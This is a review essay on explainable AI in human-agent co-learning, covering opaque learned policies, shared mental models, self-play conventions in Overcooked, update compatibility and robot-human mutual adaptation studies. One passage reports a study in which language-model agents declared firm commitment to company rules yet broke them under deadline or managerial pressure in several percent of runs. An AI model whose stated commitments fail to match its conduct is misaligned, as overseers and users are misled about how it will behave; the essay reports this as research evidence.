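# Explainable AI and Human-Agent Co-Learning: Working with Partners Whose Reasoning Is Opaque

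## Co-learning, opaque agents and the case for explanation

In human-agent co-learning, a person and an AI agent do a task together repeatedly, and both change their behaviour as they learn about the task and each other. An agent here is an AI system, in software or in a robot, that chooses its own actions. Most modern agents learn their behaviour from data or practice, so the people working with them can see what they do but not why. Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to give people an understandable account of why such a system did what it did. Many researchers conclude that co-learning requires explainable agents.

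Some of the interest comes from industry. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (2025), Mussi, Metelli and colleagues propose co-learning for the control rooms of power grids, railways and air traffic. On a power grid, for example, an AI assistant would recommend ways to relieve an overloaded line and keep learning from the operators' responses. Mussi and colleagues want agents transparent enough for operators to learn from, but concede that real-world examples remain limited.

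In a laboratory game described in *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (Tjomsland, Shafti and Faisal, 2019), a person and a UR10, an industrial robot arm, share control of a tray and must get a ball past obstacles to a goal. The tray tilts about two perpendicular axes. The person controls one by tilting a smaller tray by hand, and the robot controls the other. *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues, 2020) describes a later maze version, designed so that neither player can solve it alone. The robot starts with no training, and the pair gets results within 30 minutes of play. The players give each other no explanations, since the experimenters wanted to see how people and robots adjust to each other through movement.

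The robot's policy is the rule that turns what it observes, such as the ball's position, into a tilt. Here the policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The robot tries tilts, receives a score for the results, and adjusts the network so that tilts that led to higher scores become more likely. The algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, needs relatively little practice, which matters because every trial takes up a human partner's time.

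The person also learns, and after a few rounds they have a working picture of how the robot behaves and where it fails, which psychologists call a mental model. Two partners have a shared mental model when their expectations about the task, their roles and each other are compatible. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, describe this sharing as the overlap in a Venn diagram and point out that some gaps are worse than others. For example, if two people each believe the other is responsible for a critical step, nobody does it.

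Co-adaptation is change in both partners' behaviour in response to each other, whether or not it lasts. In co-learning, both partners must also keep the results and use them again in later situations. The robot in the maze game meets this requirement fairly well. Shafti and colleagues found that each participant's agent came to reflect how that participant plays, so a person paired with someone else's agent has a partner that behaves differently from their own. It is harder to tell what the human players retained beyond a feel for this particular tray and robot.

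### Why a trained policy is opaque

A programmer who writes a controller by hand can point to the line that tilts the tray left, but a neural network has no such line. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sum through a simple curve and sends the result to the next layer. A modest network with eight inputs, two layers of 256 units and one output has about 68,000 adjustable numbers, and nearly all of them can affect any given tilt. Engineers choose the layout, the scoring and the training algorithm, but training sets the numbers. The engineers can print out the entire policy and compute exactly which tilt it will produce for any position of the ball, yet still be unable to explain why it tilts left. *Six Challenges for Human-AI Co-learning* (van den Bosch, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2019) attributes this difficulty to the way such a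 network spreads its knowledge across all its connections.

A human partner cannot always tell from an action why the robot took it, because the same action can have several reasons. Suppose the robot always tilts the tray early when the ball nears a certain corner. It may be responding to the ball's speed or to its partner's habit of overshooting there. Either reason would produce the same behaviour with this partner but different behaviour with another, so a mental model based on the wrong one would fail when the partner changes.

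An agent is opaque, or a "black box", when people can see its inputs and actions but not its reasons. Designers can avoid this problem by giving the agent an interpretable policy, whose structure serves as its explanation. For the tray, this might be a small decision tree with the branch "if the ball is left of the gap and rolling left, tilt right". A person can follow the branches down to the action, and this explanation always matches the policy because the agent uses the same tree to choose its actions.

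Alternatively, designers can keep the network and use a separate procedure to produce a post-hoc explanation. LIME, a well-known example, approximates the complicated model with a simple one, which the person reads instead. Such an explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the behaviour. Faithfulness is not guaranteed, because a simple model can match the network's tilts closely while relying on different features of the scene.

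The line between readable and unreadable models is also less firm than computer scientists tend to assume. A regression model, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, is usually considered readable. Merry and colleagues object that most readers could not understand one with 1,000 inputs and hundreds of interaction terms. They contrast it with EuroSCORE II, a model that estimates the risk of heart surgery from a small number of factors, which trained clinicians can interpret but many of their patients cannot. They therefore ask "understandable *by whom*?" and define explainability by the audience, the language and the purpose of the explanation. This demand is awkward but useful for co-learning, since a decision tree that an engineer reads easily may not help a rescue worker with ten seconds to spare.

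### How explanation entered the study of co-learning

The earliest study of mutual adaptation in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, a scoping review by Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), is Yamada and Yamaguchi (2002). People played a "mind reading" game with an animated agent on a screen, in which each player tried to predict the other's hidden state. So the field began with the question of how a person might learn to infer the hidden workings of a partner. For the next fifteen years or so, about one study appeared each year, many of them on simulated waiters or rehabilitation devices. Publication picked up sharply around 2021.

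Two conceptual papers from 2019 tied co-learning to explanation. The first is a short proposal by Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2019), *Human-AI Co-Learning for Data-Driven AI*, which sets three requirements:

- **Mutual understanding.** Each partner can anticipate the other and the other can anticipate it, weaknesses included.
- **Mutual benefits**, or "reciprocity". The partners complement and correct each other, so that together they achieve what neither could alone.
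- **Mutual growth.** Both go on reflecting on what they do and revising their abilities.

For mutual understanding, the agent has to learn to explain its behavior and decisions. Huang and colleagues complain that researchers have concentrated on this half of the problem. They think people must also learn to express their intentions in a form the agent can use, to adapt their vocabulary, and to teach. They planned to try this out in a "playground" where designers would label images and train an AI to detect objects in them, but the proposal has no results.

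Van den Bosch and colleagues derive six challenges for co-learning from an imagined disaster response and the literature on teamwork. In the scenario, a drone and a ground robot search a valley with their human operators, and every team member has a software assistant. When the drone finds the planned route blocked, the ground robot changes course, and its assistant supplies an explanation that reaches the team leader along with the new arrival time. Agents need a shared vocabulary and a shared set of work agreements that they can update as they learn. Each agent also needs models of the task, of itself, and of its partners' goals, knowledge and emotions. Finally, each needs the means and training to communicate and explain its experiences to the rest of the team.

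Their argument for the last of these is the core of the case for explanation. A network learns associations between numbers, while people discuss tasks in concepts. Without a translation between the two, the agent cannot tell its human partner what it has learned, so the partner cannot correct it. The argument is plausible, but their own discussion also gives reasons to doubt it. People also have knowledge they cannot put into words, such as how much force to apply to a steering wheel in a right turn, yet human teams manage to work together. This suggests that partners can learn a good deal from each other without a translation.

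The strength of the argument depends partly on how co-learning is defined, and the definitions are loose. Kumar and colleagues found "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" used interchangeably, and some papers on "mutual" adaptation in which only the agent adapts. They adopt a two-stage definition from Emma van Zoelen: partners first adapt to the task and each other, then sustain the behaviour that works through communication. This definition nearly settles the question in advance, because it excludes any agent that cannot communicate what it has learned. The more recent *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, by Van Zoelen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, describes co-learning as learning from interactions about the task, each other and the team, and treats sharing knowledge as a way to support it. Under that description, the value of explanation is an empirical question.

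The scoping review does not settle the case for explanation. It covers about eighty studies (the text gives the total as 77 in some places and 82 in others), many with few participants. Reinforcement learning is the most common technique, so opaque policies are probably common too, but Kumar and colleagues leave the "black box issue of AI" to future research.

### What people need from an agent on their team

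Engineers who study teamwork between people and machines have asked what an agent must make possible for its partners. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that people need to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to be able to redirect it smoothly when they see a reason to step in. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson and colleagues (2014) added predictability and defined all the requirements as mutual between people and machines.

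| Requirement | What one partner provides | What the other does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Makes the relevant parts of its status, and of its knowledge of the team, task and surroundings, visible | Notices the signals and interprets them |
| Predictability | Acts regularly enough for others to rely on | Takes those expected actions into account when choosing its own |
| Directability | Accepts direction from others | Gives direction, through commands, suggestions or a well-timed warning |

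The table does not include reasons. The robot in the tray game is observable because its partner can watch the tilt, and it may become predictable through practice alone. It is barely directable, since the person can influence it only by moving the ball.

An agent's reasons become relevant when people cannot predict what it will do. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which a team of scientists worked with a desert robot they could not watch directly. Questions about why the robot had made certain decisions kept causing problems. Johnson and colleagues classify this as a failure of predictability. But if people ask "why" mainly to foresee what comes next, long practice or a plain status display might serve them as well as an explanation. Van den Bosch and colleagues instead list explainability as a requirement in its own right, calling it an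 important prerequisite for collaboration and learning, though they limit the need to circumstances in which partners want each other's behaviour clarified.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows the same gap. It lists ten rules for agents as team players, taken from Johnson's group and related work. For example, an agent should be predictable and directable, signal its status and intentions, and negotiate over goals. None of the rules requires it to give reasons. Mueller and colleagues still conclude that machines must make themselves "observable and understandable", although being understandable requires somewhat more than the rules do.

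### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Tong (2026) makes the boldest recent version of the claim that explanation is a precondition for co-learning. Tong argues that explainable AI leads to co-adaptation, which leads to shared mental models, and that mutual understanding has to be engineered because it does not emerge spontaneously. The paper is a review that proposes this causal chain without testing it. The claim that explanation leads to co-learning can also mean at least three things: that explanation is necessary, that it is sufficient, or that it makes co-learning faster or better. Each requires different evidence.

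One clear counterexample would refute the claim that co-learning requires explanation, and the maze game comes close to being one. Seven people and their robots adapted to each other without explanations, which refutes the claim for co-adaptation in a fast physical task. But co-learning in the strict sense would also require the people to apply what they learned in new situations, and the tray game is a poor guide to disaster response, where partners plan ahead and divide up roles. A defender of the claim could argue more narrowly that people cannot learn certain things without an explanation, such as what the robot has never encountered. That claim is better than the general one because it specifies what the person should learn, so an experimenter can test whether they learned it.

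Explanation is not sufficient for co-learning, though designers implicitly assume it is when they add an explanation display to an agent and expect a partnership to follow. Huang and colleagues in effect reject this assumption, since they hold that people must learn to teach as well. An agent with a frozen policy can also explain itself well and still learn nothing from its partner. Better understanding may not help the team either. *A study into Human AI Co-Learning* (Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and van den Bosch, 2021) improved what people learned about a robot in a simulated rescue task without improving the team's performance.

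That leaves the claim that explanation helps. Johnson and colleagues distinguish "hard" dependencies, which a joint activity cannot do without, from "soft" ones, which offer partners a chance to do it better. On this last view explanation is a soft dependency. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, put the idea into equations. Human expertise H changes over time according to

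dH/dt = α₁F − β₁C

where F is the knowledge and feedback that the person receives from the agent, C is the person's mental workload, and α₁ and β₁ set how strongly each one counts. A matching equation governs the agent's competence, with feedback from the person raising it and a changing environment eroding it. The model also includes a feedback loop in which better explanations make both partners learn faster.

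Maathuis and Cools ran the model on an imaginary case in which an officer and an AI weigh the expected harm to civilians from a planned cyberattack on an air-defence network. Human expertise and AI competence both rise during the first 30 simulated minutes. No people took part, and the benefit of explanation was built into the model, so the rise is not evidence that explanations help. The simulation does make the hypothesis precise. To test it, researchers would have to give comparable groups the same task and agent, but provide explanations to only some of them. They would also have to decide in advance whether improvement means that the person understands the agent, that the team performs well, or that the gains persist when the situation changes.

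The equation also shows how an explanation could do harm. In the model, workload depends on the pace of the task and how much of it the agent handles, but not on the effort of reading explanations, which real operators have to make. If an explanation adds ΔF to the feedback and ΔC to the workload, it speeds up the person's learning only when α₁ΔF is greater than β₁ΔC.

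## Finding out what the agent's opacity prevents people from learning

An explanation is worth reading only if people learn something from it that they would not have learned by working with the agent. Before adding one, a designer needs to know what people are failing to learn. Opacity can block learning in at least five ways, and an observer can often see signs of each by watching the partners work.

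| What an observer may see | What the person may be unable to find out |
|---|---|
| The person predicts the agent well until the circumstances change | Which of several possible reasons produced the behaviour |
| After a failure, both partners change what they do and fail again | Whose choice caused the failure |
| The partners collide or wait for each other, though each does well with other partners | Which habits the agent acquired from practising with other AI agents |
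| Mistakes increase after an update, in cases where the person used to rely on the agent | What the update changed |
| The agent seems to accept every correction, then fails somewhere new | What the agent has not yet learned |

These signs are only leads. A tired operator also makes more mistakes, and an update can coincide with a harder batch of work.

### Several reasons fit the same behaviour

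Suppose a warehouse robot skips an aisle where its human partner expected it to fetch a part. The partner should clear the aisle if it is blocked, charge the robot if its battery is low, or correct the robot's map if it is missing the shelf that holds the part.

Bayes' rule shows how much the skip reveals. The partner starts with a prior for each cause, which is its probability before the skip. They multiply each prior by a likelihood, the chance that the robot would skip the aisle if that were the cause, and then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

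P(cause | skip) = P(skip | cause) × P(cause) / P(skip)

With the invented numbers below, the three products are 0.45, 0.18 and 0.20, so P(skip) is 0.83.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of a skip | After one skip | After two skips | After one skip and the message "shelf unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle blocked | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Battery low | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
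| Shelf unknown | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

The first skip hardly changes the partner's opinion, because the robot would probably skip the aisle in all three cases. The second skip also changes little, even if the partner treats it as fresh evidence about the same cause. The robot would have to skip the aisle nine times before the unknown shelf became the most likely cause, and even then its probability would be only 0.50. This estimate is optimistic, because if the policy always produces the same action in the same situation, the second skip adds no information. The partner may therefore become more confident with practice while holding the wrong mental model, and discover the mistake only when someone clears the aisle and the robot still skips it.

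Suppose that after the first skip the robot displays the message "shelf unknown". It does this with probability 0.9 when the message is true and 0.05 when it is false. The message is therefore 18 times more likely to appear if it is true, so seeing it raises the odds of an unknown shelf from about 0.32 to 5.7, a probability of 0.85. If the robot displayed the message equally often whether or not it was true, the odds would not change.

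Language models can produce useless statements of this kind in fluent English. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, asked three models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to bend it. They then gave each model a workplace decision, usually with added pressure such as a deadline or an insistent manager, and challenged its first answer. A separate model graded the stated commitment to the rules as strong or absolute in all 5,760 runs. Yet in the standard set-up the three models ended up breaking the rules in 2.9%, 5.5% and 6.2% of runs. Since the models made the same promise before violations as before compliance, the promise did not help predict which would follow. Kang and colleagues think a more specific question might have drawn more revealing answers, but they did not try one. Designers therefore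 have to check an agent's statements against its behaviour before relying on them.

### Nobody can tell whose choice caused a joint failure

Partners often get a single result for what both of them did. Whether they can trace a failure depends on how their work fits together. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sort studies of human-AI teams using a classification from psychology:

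- **Pooled work.** Members contribute separately, so a supervisor can count each one's mistakes.
- **Sequential work.** One member has to act before another can, and someone can inspect the work at the handover.
- **Reciprocal work.** Two members go back and forth.
- **Intensive work.** The whole team works as a unit.

In reciprocal and intensive work, the result depends on the combination of choices, so the result alone does not show how to divide the blame.

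*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers use to study teamwork. A player who prefers tomatoes tries to make tomato soup, but the agent ignores this preference and keeps adding onions, so they make mixed soups that match no order and earn nothing.

In a simplified version, each partner adds one ingredient, and the soup sells only if the two match. If the person adds a tomato and the agent adds an onion, the soup doesn't sell, but it would have if either partner alone had switched. To decide what to do next, the person needs to know why the agent chose the onion, because waiting for the agent to adjust makes sense only if it can. The agent may not have detected the tomato, may have detected it but given it no weight, or may never have learned to make tomato soup.

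If both partners blame themselves, they may switch ingredients at the same time and make another mixed soup. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes the general risk that when each partner adapts to the other, their behaviour can oscillate or drift without settling on anything that works. The agent has a similar problem in training. The robot in the tray game learned from a score that depended partly on how the person tilted the other axis, so a good tilt could get a bad score because the person made a mistake.

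The evidence for this part of the diagnosis is weaker than for the rest. The structure of the task shows that it can be impossible to tell from the results which partner was at fault, and the soup example shows the kind of failure that follows, but neither measures how often people blame the wrong partner. An experimenter could measure this by secretly introducing errors on either side and asking people after each failure whose error it was.

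### The agent follows conventions it learned with other AI agents

A convention is a way of coordinating that works because everyone involved follows it, such as driving on the left. Biswas and colleagues define it as one of several joint solutions to the same task. Two conventions are incompatible if the partners fail at the task when each follows a different one. For example, a driver who keeps left and one who keeps right can crash even if both are excellent drivers.

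Agents pick up conventions through self-play, which means practising with copies of themselves. Self-play has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go, but *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this success does not carry over to teamwork. In a competitive game, an agent can plan for the best possible opponent, and it does better than planned if a human opponent blunders. In one of the paper's examples, it plans for a reward of 3 and gets 7. In a cooperative game, the agent may choose a move that earns both players 8 if the partner makes the ideal reply, but only 1, the worst possible outcome, if the partner makes a different one.

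Agents that practise together can also develop private signals. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players give each other hints, trained agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. Carroll and colleagues say no human would immediately understand this convention.

To measure the problem, they built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the game that is now a standard test of human-AI coordination. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. Each of the five kitchens poses a different challenge. One is so cramped that players easily collide, and another separates the players so that neither can make and serve soup alone.

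Carroll and colleagues trained one agent by self-play and another by population-based training, in which agents practise with a changing group of other agents. They trained a third agent with a model that imitated human players. They had recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, and they built the model from some of these. They used the rest to build a separate simulated player for testing the agents. Sixty people recruited online then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Teams with the third agent scored higher than teams with either of the other agents in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of those teams in the remaining two. The third agent's overall advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01).

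The failures were easy to see. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. It would wait for its partner to deliver the soup from that pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained only with AI partners usually relied on everyone going round in one particular direction. People followed no such rule, so the agent and the person kept colliding until the person gave way.

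In the cramped kitchen, an agent carrying soup would keep to one route even when a person was standing in it, and some players learned to stay clear. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why the gap between agents was smaller with real people than in simulation, where the artificial partner could not adapt. So people can learn some private conventions through practice alone, but they lose soups while they practice.

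Carroll and colleagues discuss another possible explanation for the result. The imitation of human play was erratic, so practising with it may simply have prepared the agent for a wider range of situations. They doubt this, because population-based training should have had some of the same benefit and did not help, but they do not rule it out. The study did not test explanations. Telling partners that the agent uses only the top pot might have made it less opaque and saved them some waiting, but the agent would still have been too rigid to use the other pot.

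Later researchers have trained agents to adapt to people's conventions, and one result shows how hard those conventions are to recognise. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen. Of 5,000 game situations that one agent encountered with them, only 2,349 matched a particular convention with a probability above one half. In the rest, behaviour did not clearly indicate which convention was in use.

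Biswas and colleagues point out that an agent may do reasonably well with many partners while ignoring all of them, so smooth teamwork can also mislead people about whether the agent is responding to its partner. An observer can check by asking the person to change strategy and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

### An update invalidates what the person has learned

An update to an agent can suddenly make a person's knowledge of its habits out of date, even if they had learned those habits well. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019; a short version of their conference paper *Updates in Human-AI Teams*) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then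 installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and may make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score. It is the share of the cases that the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

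Suppose the old version of an agent gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new version gets 86 right, including 70 that the old version also got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Old version wrong** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Total** | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 70/80, or 0.875. The new version makes six fewer errors overall, but ten of its 14 errors are in cases where the person had learned to trust the agent.

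Bansal and colleagues set up an online game to see how much damage this can do. Workers inspected objects on an assembly line with an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's recommendation or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so someone who always accepted would break even on average. Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. The true labels were random, so nobody could learn to do the inspection themselves.

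Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the errors stayed in the same region but became rarer. For a second group, the error region shrank, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares, so the update introduced no new errors. For the third group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Until they learned the new pattern, people in this group did worse than those whose Marvin had not been updated. Updates that introduced no new errors improved the team's results.

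With the same payments in the 100-case example, a person who knows exactly where the old version fails accepts its 80 correct recommendations and earns $3.20. If they keep the same habits after the update, they accept 70 correct recommendations and ten wrong ones and earn $1.20, which is $2 less than before. If they learn exactly where the new version fails, they earn $3.44, which is 24 cents more than before.

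Ordinary retraining does little to prevent this. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and retrained them on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The new models were more accurate, but their average compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Most updates change the data much less, so these scores may be unusually low. But *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that even the slightest changes to the training process led to "negative flips" in text classifiers, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

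Developers can train for compatibility. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L_c = L + λD

L is the usual measure of error. D is the same measure, but counts only cases that the old version got right, and λ sets how much weight D gets. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but high compatibility meant losing more. *MUSCLE* (2024) applies the idea to language models by training an add-on component that keeps a new version closer to the old one.

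The score is an imperfect measure of harm because it counts every case the old version got right equally. If the person never relied on the agent in the ten cases that went wrong, the update does not harm them. Bansal and colleagues also define local compatibility, which counts only cases where the person trusted the agent, but it requires the developer to know each person's mental model.

More recent work shows that language models also change in ways their users could not predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of language models that grade essays. All five updates changed how harshly the model graded, but in no consistent direction. A standard measure of agreement between graders rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6. The models ran on a hosted platform, so changes in the software around them may explain part of these differences.

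Many agents also keep notes about their role and past work, which ought to carry over when a developer replaces the underlying model. Kang and colleagues tested this by giving their three models the same role description and the same memories of resisting pressure. Swapping one model for another changed how often the agent followed the rules by 3.3 percentage points in one pairing and 2.5 in another, with no detectable change in the third. Both differences are small, and the second was barely significant. More interesting for co-learning, the notes raised compliance by 5.8 points in one model but had no detectable effect in the other two. Kang and colleagues wrote the memories themselves, so the test does not show what would happen to lessons an agent had accumulated with a real partner. It does suggest that saving those lessons in a file may not be enough to carry them over to a new model.

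Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the underlying problem "update opacity". It occurs when even experts cannot say why the current version of a system gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. For example, a doctor might see the system give a different diagnosis for the same patient details than it did last month. An ordinary post-hoc explanation describes only how the current version reached its answer, so it does not show why the answer changed. The doctor can also run into this problem without a new update, by moving between two hospitals that have each retrained their copy on local data.

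Hatherley considers explanations that compare the two versions, and "update cards" that list what has changed. The comparisons would still be approximations, the cards would be impractical for a system that changes every other day, and both would give busy people more to read. Bansal and colleagues add that developers often cannot summarise the change in terms people understand. Their experiment measured the damage an update does, but no group received an explanation of the update, so it did not test whether explaining the change would help.

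One objection is that human experts also change their minds without telling anyone. Hatherley replies that colleagues can ask them why. This reply is weaker for language-model agents because they also answer when asked, though their answers may be no more informative than the promises Kang and colleagues collected.

People do adjust when they know something has changed. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 2023 and 2024 and found that users settled into their own ways of phrasing requests within three to five sessions. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their phrasing again, about as much as newcomers do. But these users had chosen to try a new model, whereas an unannounced update gives people no cue to explore. Even an announced update can be unwelcome. Zhu and colleagues note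 that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users complained that their usual prompting strategies no longer worked as well.

### The agent's gaps are hidden from the person teaching it

In co-learning the person also teaches, and needs to find out what the agent doesn't know to choose the next lesson. This is difficult when the agent does the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose the warehouse robot's partner steers it around a spill. The robot may learn to avoid wet floors, or only to avoid that aisle. If the spill is still there the next day, the robot goes around it either way, and the partner concludes that the lesson worked. If the robot learned only to avoid the aisle, the partner may not find out until there is a spill somewhere else.

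In *Understanding Is a Process*, Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) point out that a system can pass a test without having the knowledge the test was meant to measure. They compare the remedy to a teacher asking pupils to show their work, which reveals where the reasoning went wrong. They also argue that only questions in natural language can establish whether a machine understands, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. Adding a little noise to a picture can make an image classifier change its answer, which exposes a gap in what it has learned without using words. A teacher who cannot question an agent can still look for such gaps by varying the situation.

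In *Assessing Policy Updates*, a study with 280 people, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) showed that it matters a great deal which situation the teacher sees. Participants watched an agent cross a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, and corrected its moves over five rounds. After each round, the program searched a set of ready-made policies for the one that best matched the corrections so far and offered it as an update. Participants knew that an update could make the agent better or worse.

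One group received no demonstration, and the program adopted every update automatically. In this group, 74% of the updates improved the agent on the grid where the person had corrected it, but only 65% improved its average score over 18 different grids. Someone who checked only the familiar grid would overestimate how much the agent had learned.

Other groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. When the update had made the agent worse across the 18 grids, people who saw both policies on the familiar grid chose the better one only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. People who saw them on the grid where the two policies' scores differed most were right 72.7% of the time. The familiar grid was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that grid. Participants also rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent's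 behaviour. A designer who relied on those ratings might therefore have chosen the demonstration that made the harm harder to see.

This result should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the program only picked among policies that Solomon and colleagues had trained beforehand, so the agent did not learn from the corrections themselves. Second, the researchers knew the correct scoring rule and used it to find the most revealing grid. A person teaching a real agent often has preferences that nobody has written down, which makes it much harder for a program to find a situation that exposes the agent's gap.

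## Deciding whether explanations are needed when behaviour can be observed

People have learned to work with robots and game-playing agents just by watching them act, and these cases are the best test of the claim that co-learning requires explanation. How we interpret them depends largely on whether the person learned about the task, such as which way of carrying a table works better, or about the partner, such as whether it gives way when someone pushes back. A person can learn either without the other, and an experiment that records only a change in behaviour may not show which one the person learned.

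### A robot that insists or yields

In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) designed a robot that tries to change a person's strategy through its actions alone. The person and the robot must turn a table and carry it out of a room. They can get it out with the robot facing either way, but they do better if it faces the door, because its forward sensor then has a clear view of the exit. The person doesn't know about the sensor.

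The robot plans with what Nikolaidis and colleagues call the bounded-memory adaptation model:

1. Each partner follows a "mode", which is a complete way of doing the task. Here the modes are turning the table clockwise and turning it anticlockwise.
2. The person remembers only the last k steps, and assumes that the robot is following whichever mode it used most often in them.
3. If the robot's mode differs from the person's, the person switches to it with probability α and otherwise carries on as before. Someone with an α of 0 never switches, and someone with an α of 1 switches at once.
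4. The robot doesn't know α. It assigns a probability to each of five values and updates these after each of the person's actions.
5. The robot chooses the action with the highest expected reward, which means weighing the chance of winning the person over against the time that a disagreement wastes.

Suppose the robot starts with all five values equally likely, and the person refuses to switch. Since a refusal has probability 1 − α, Bayes' rule gives these results:

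| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| After one refusal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| After two refusals | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |

Now suppose the better position is worth 20 points, the worse one is worth 15, and a lost turn reduces the value of what follows by a tenth. If the robot yields, the pair gets 15. If it insists for one more turn, the pair gets 20 with probability α. Otherwise the robot yields a turn late, for 13.5. Insisting pays when

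20α + 13.5(1 − α) > 15

which is true when α is above about 0.23. The robot therefore insists after one refusal and yields after two. The real planner looks further ahead, but it makes the same trade-off.

In a pilot with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues set the memory length, k, to 1, and in 23% of cases the partners kept swapping directions at the same moment. Because the robot had just been using the person's original direction, it counted their stubborn return to that direction as a sign of flexibility. A k of 3 described people's behaviour in this task accurately.

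In the main experiment, 69 people did the task online by clicking buttons and watching videos of the table turning. The table started at a slight angle that made the worse position look closer, and the analysis left out anyone who preferred the robot's choice from the start. In the group that worked with the robot described above, 57% ended up using the better position. A second group swapped roles with the robot so that it could learn their preference, and 26% of them did (p = 0.036). A third group had a robot that never yielded, so everyone had to switch to finish, but they rated it less trustworthy than the first group rated theirs (p = 0.048). *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same advantage over one-way adaptation by the robot in social navigation and in shared control of a robot.

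More than half of the people in the first group changed their strategy without receiving an explanation, which is further evidence that co-adaptation doesn't require one. Follow-up experiments show what they had and hadn't learned.

### Learning that the robot gives in

Nikolaidis and colleagues had 43 people do the table task four times and reset the robot's estimate of α halfway through. Everyone who had switched in the first half stayed with the better position. Of those who had refused, only 13% switched in the second half, although by then they trusted the robot more than they had at the start.

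Another 58 people carried the table and then met the robot in a hallway, where the two had to pass on opposite sides. Of those who had refused to switch while carrying the table, 79% refused again in the hallway. One participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Only half of those who had switched while carrying the table switched again in the hallway. The link between the tasks was weak, since behaviour in the first explained about 12% of the variation in the second.

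The people who refused had learned something true about their partner from its behaviour alone, and they applied it in a new situation. This comes close to co-learning in the strict sense, at least on the human side. It also made the team worse at the task, because they never learned why the robot was trying to turn the other way. Some participants did guess that it was turning to face the door, but others thought that its programmers had made it move that way or that it could not go backwards. All of these reasons fit the same rotation, so seeing it again would not show which one was right, just as seeing a second skipped aisle would not in the warehouse.

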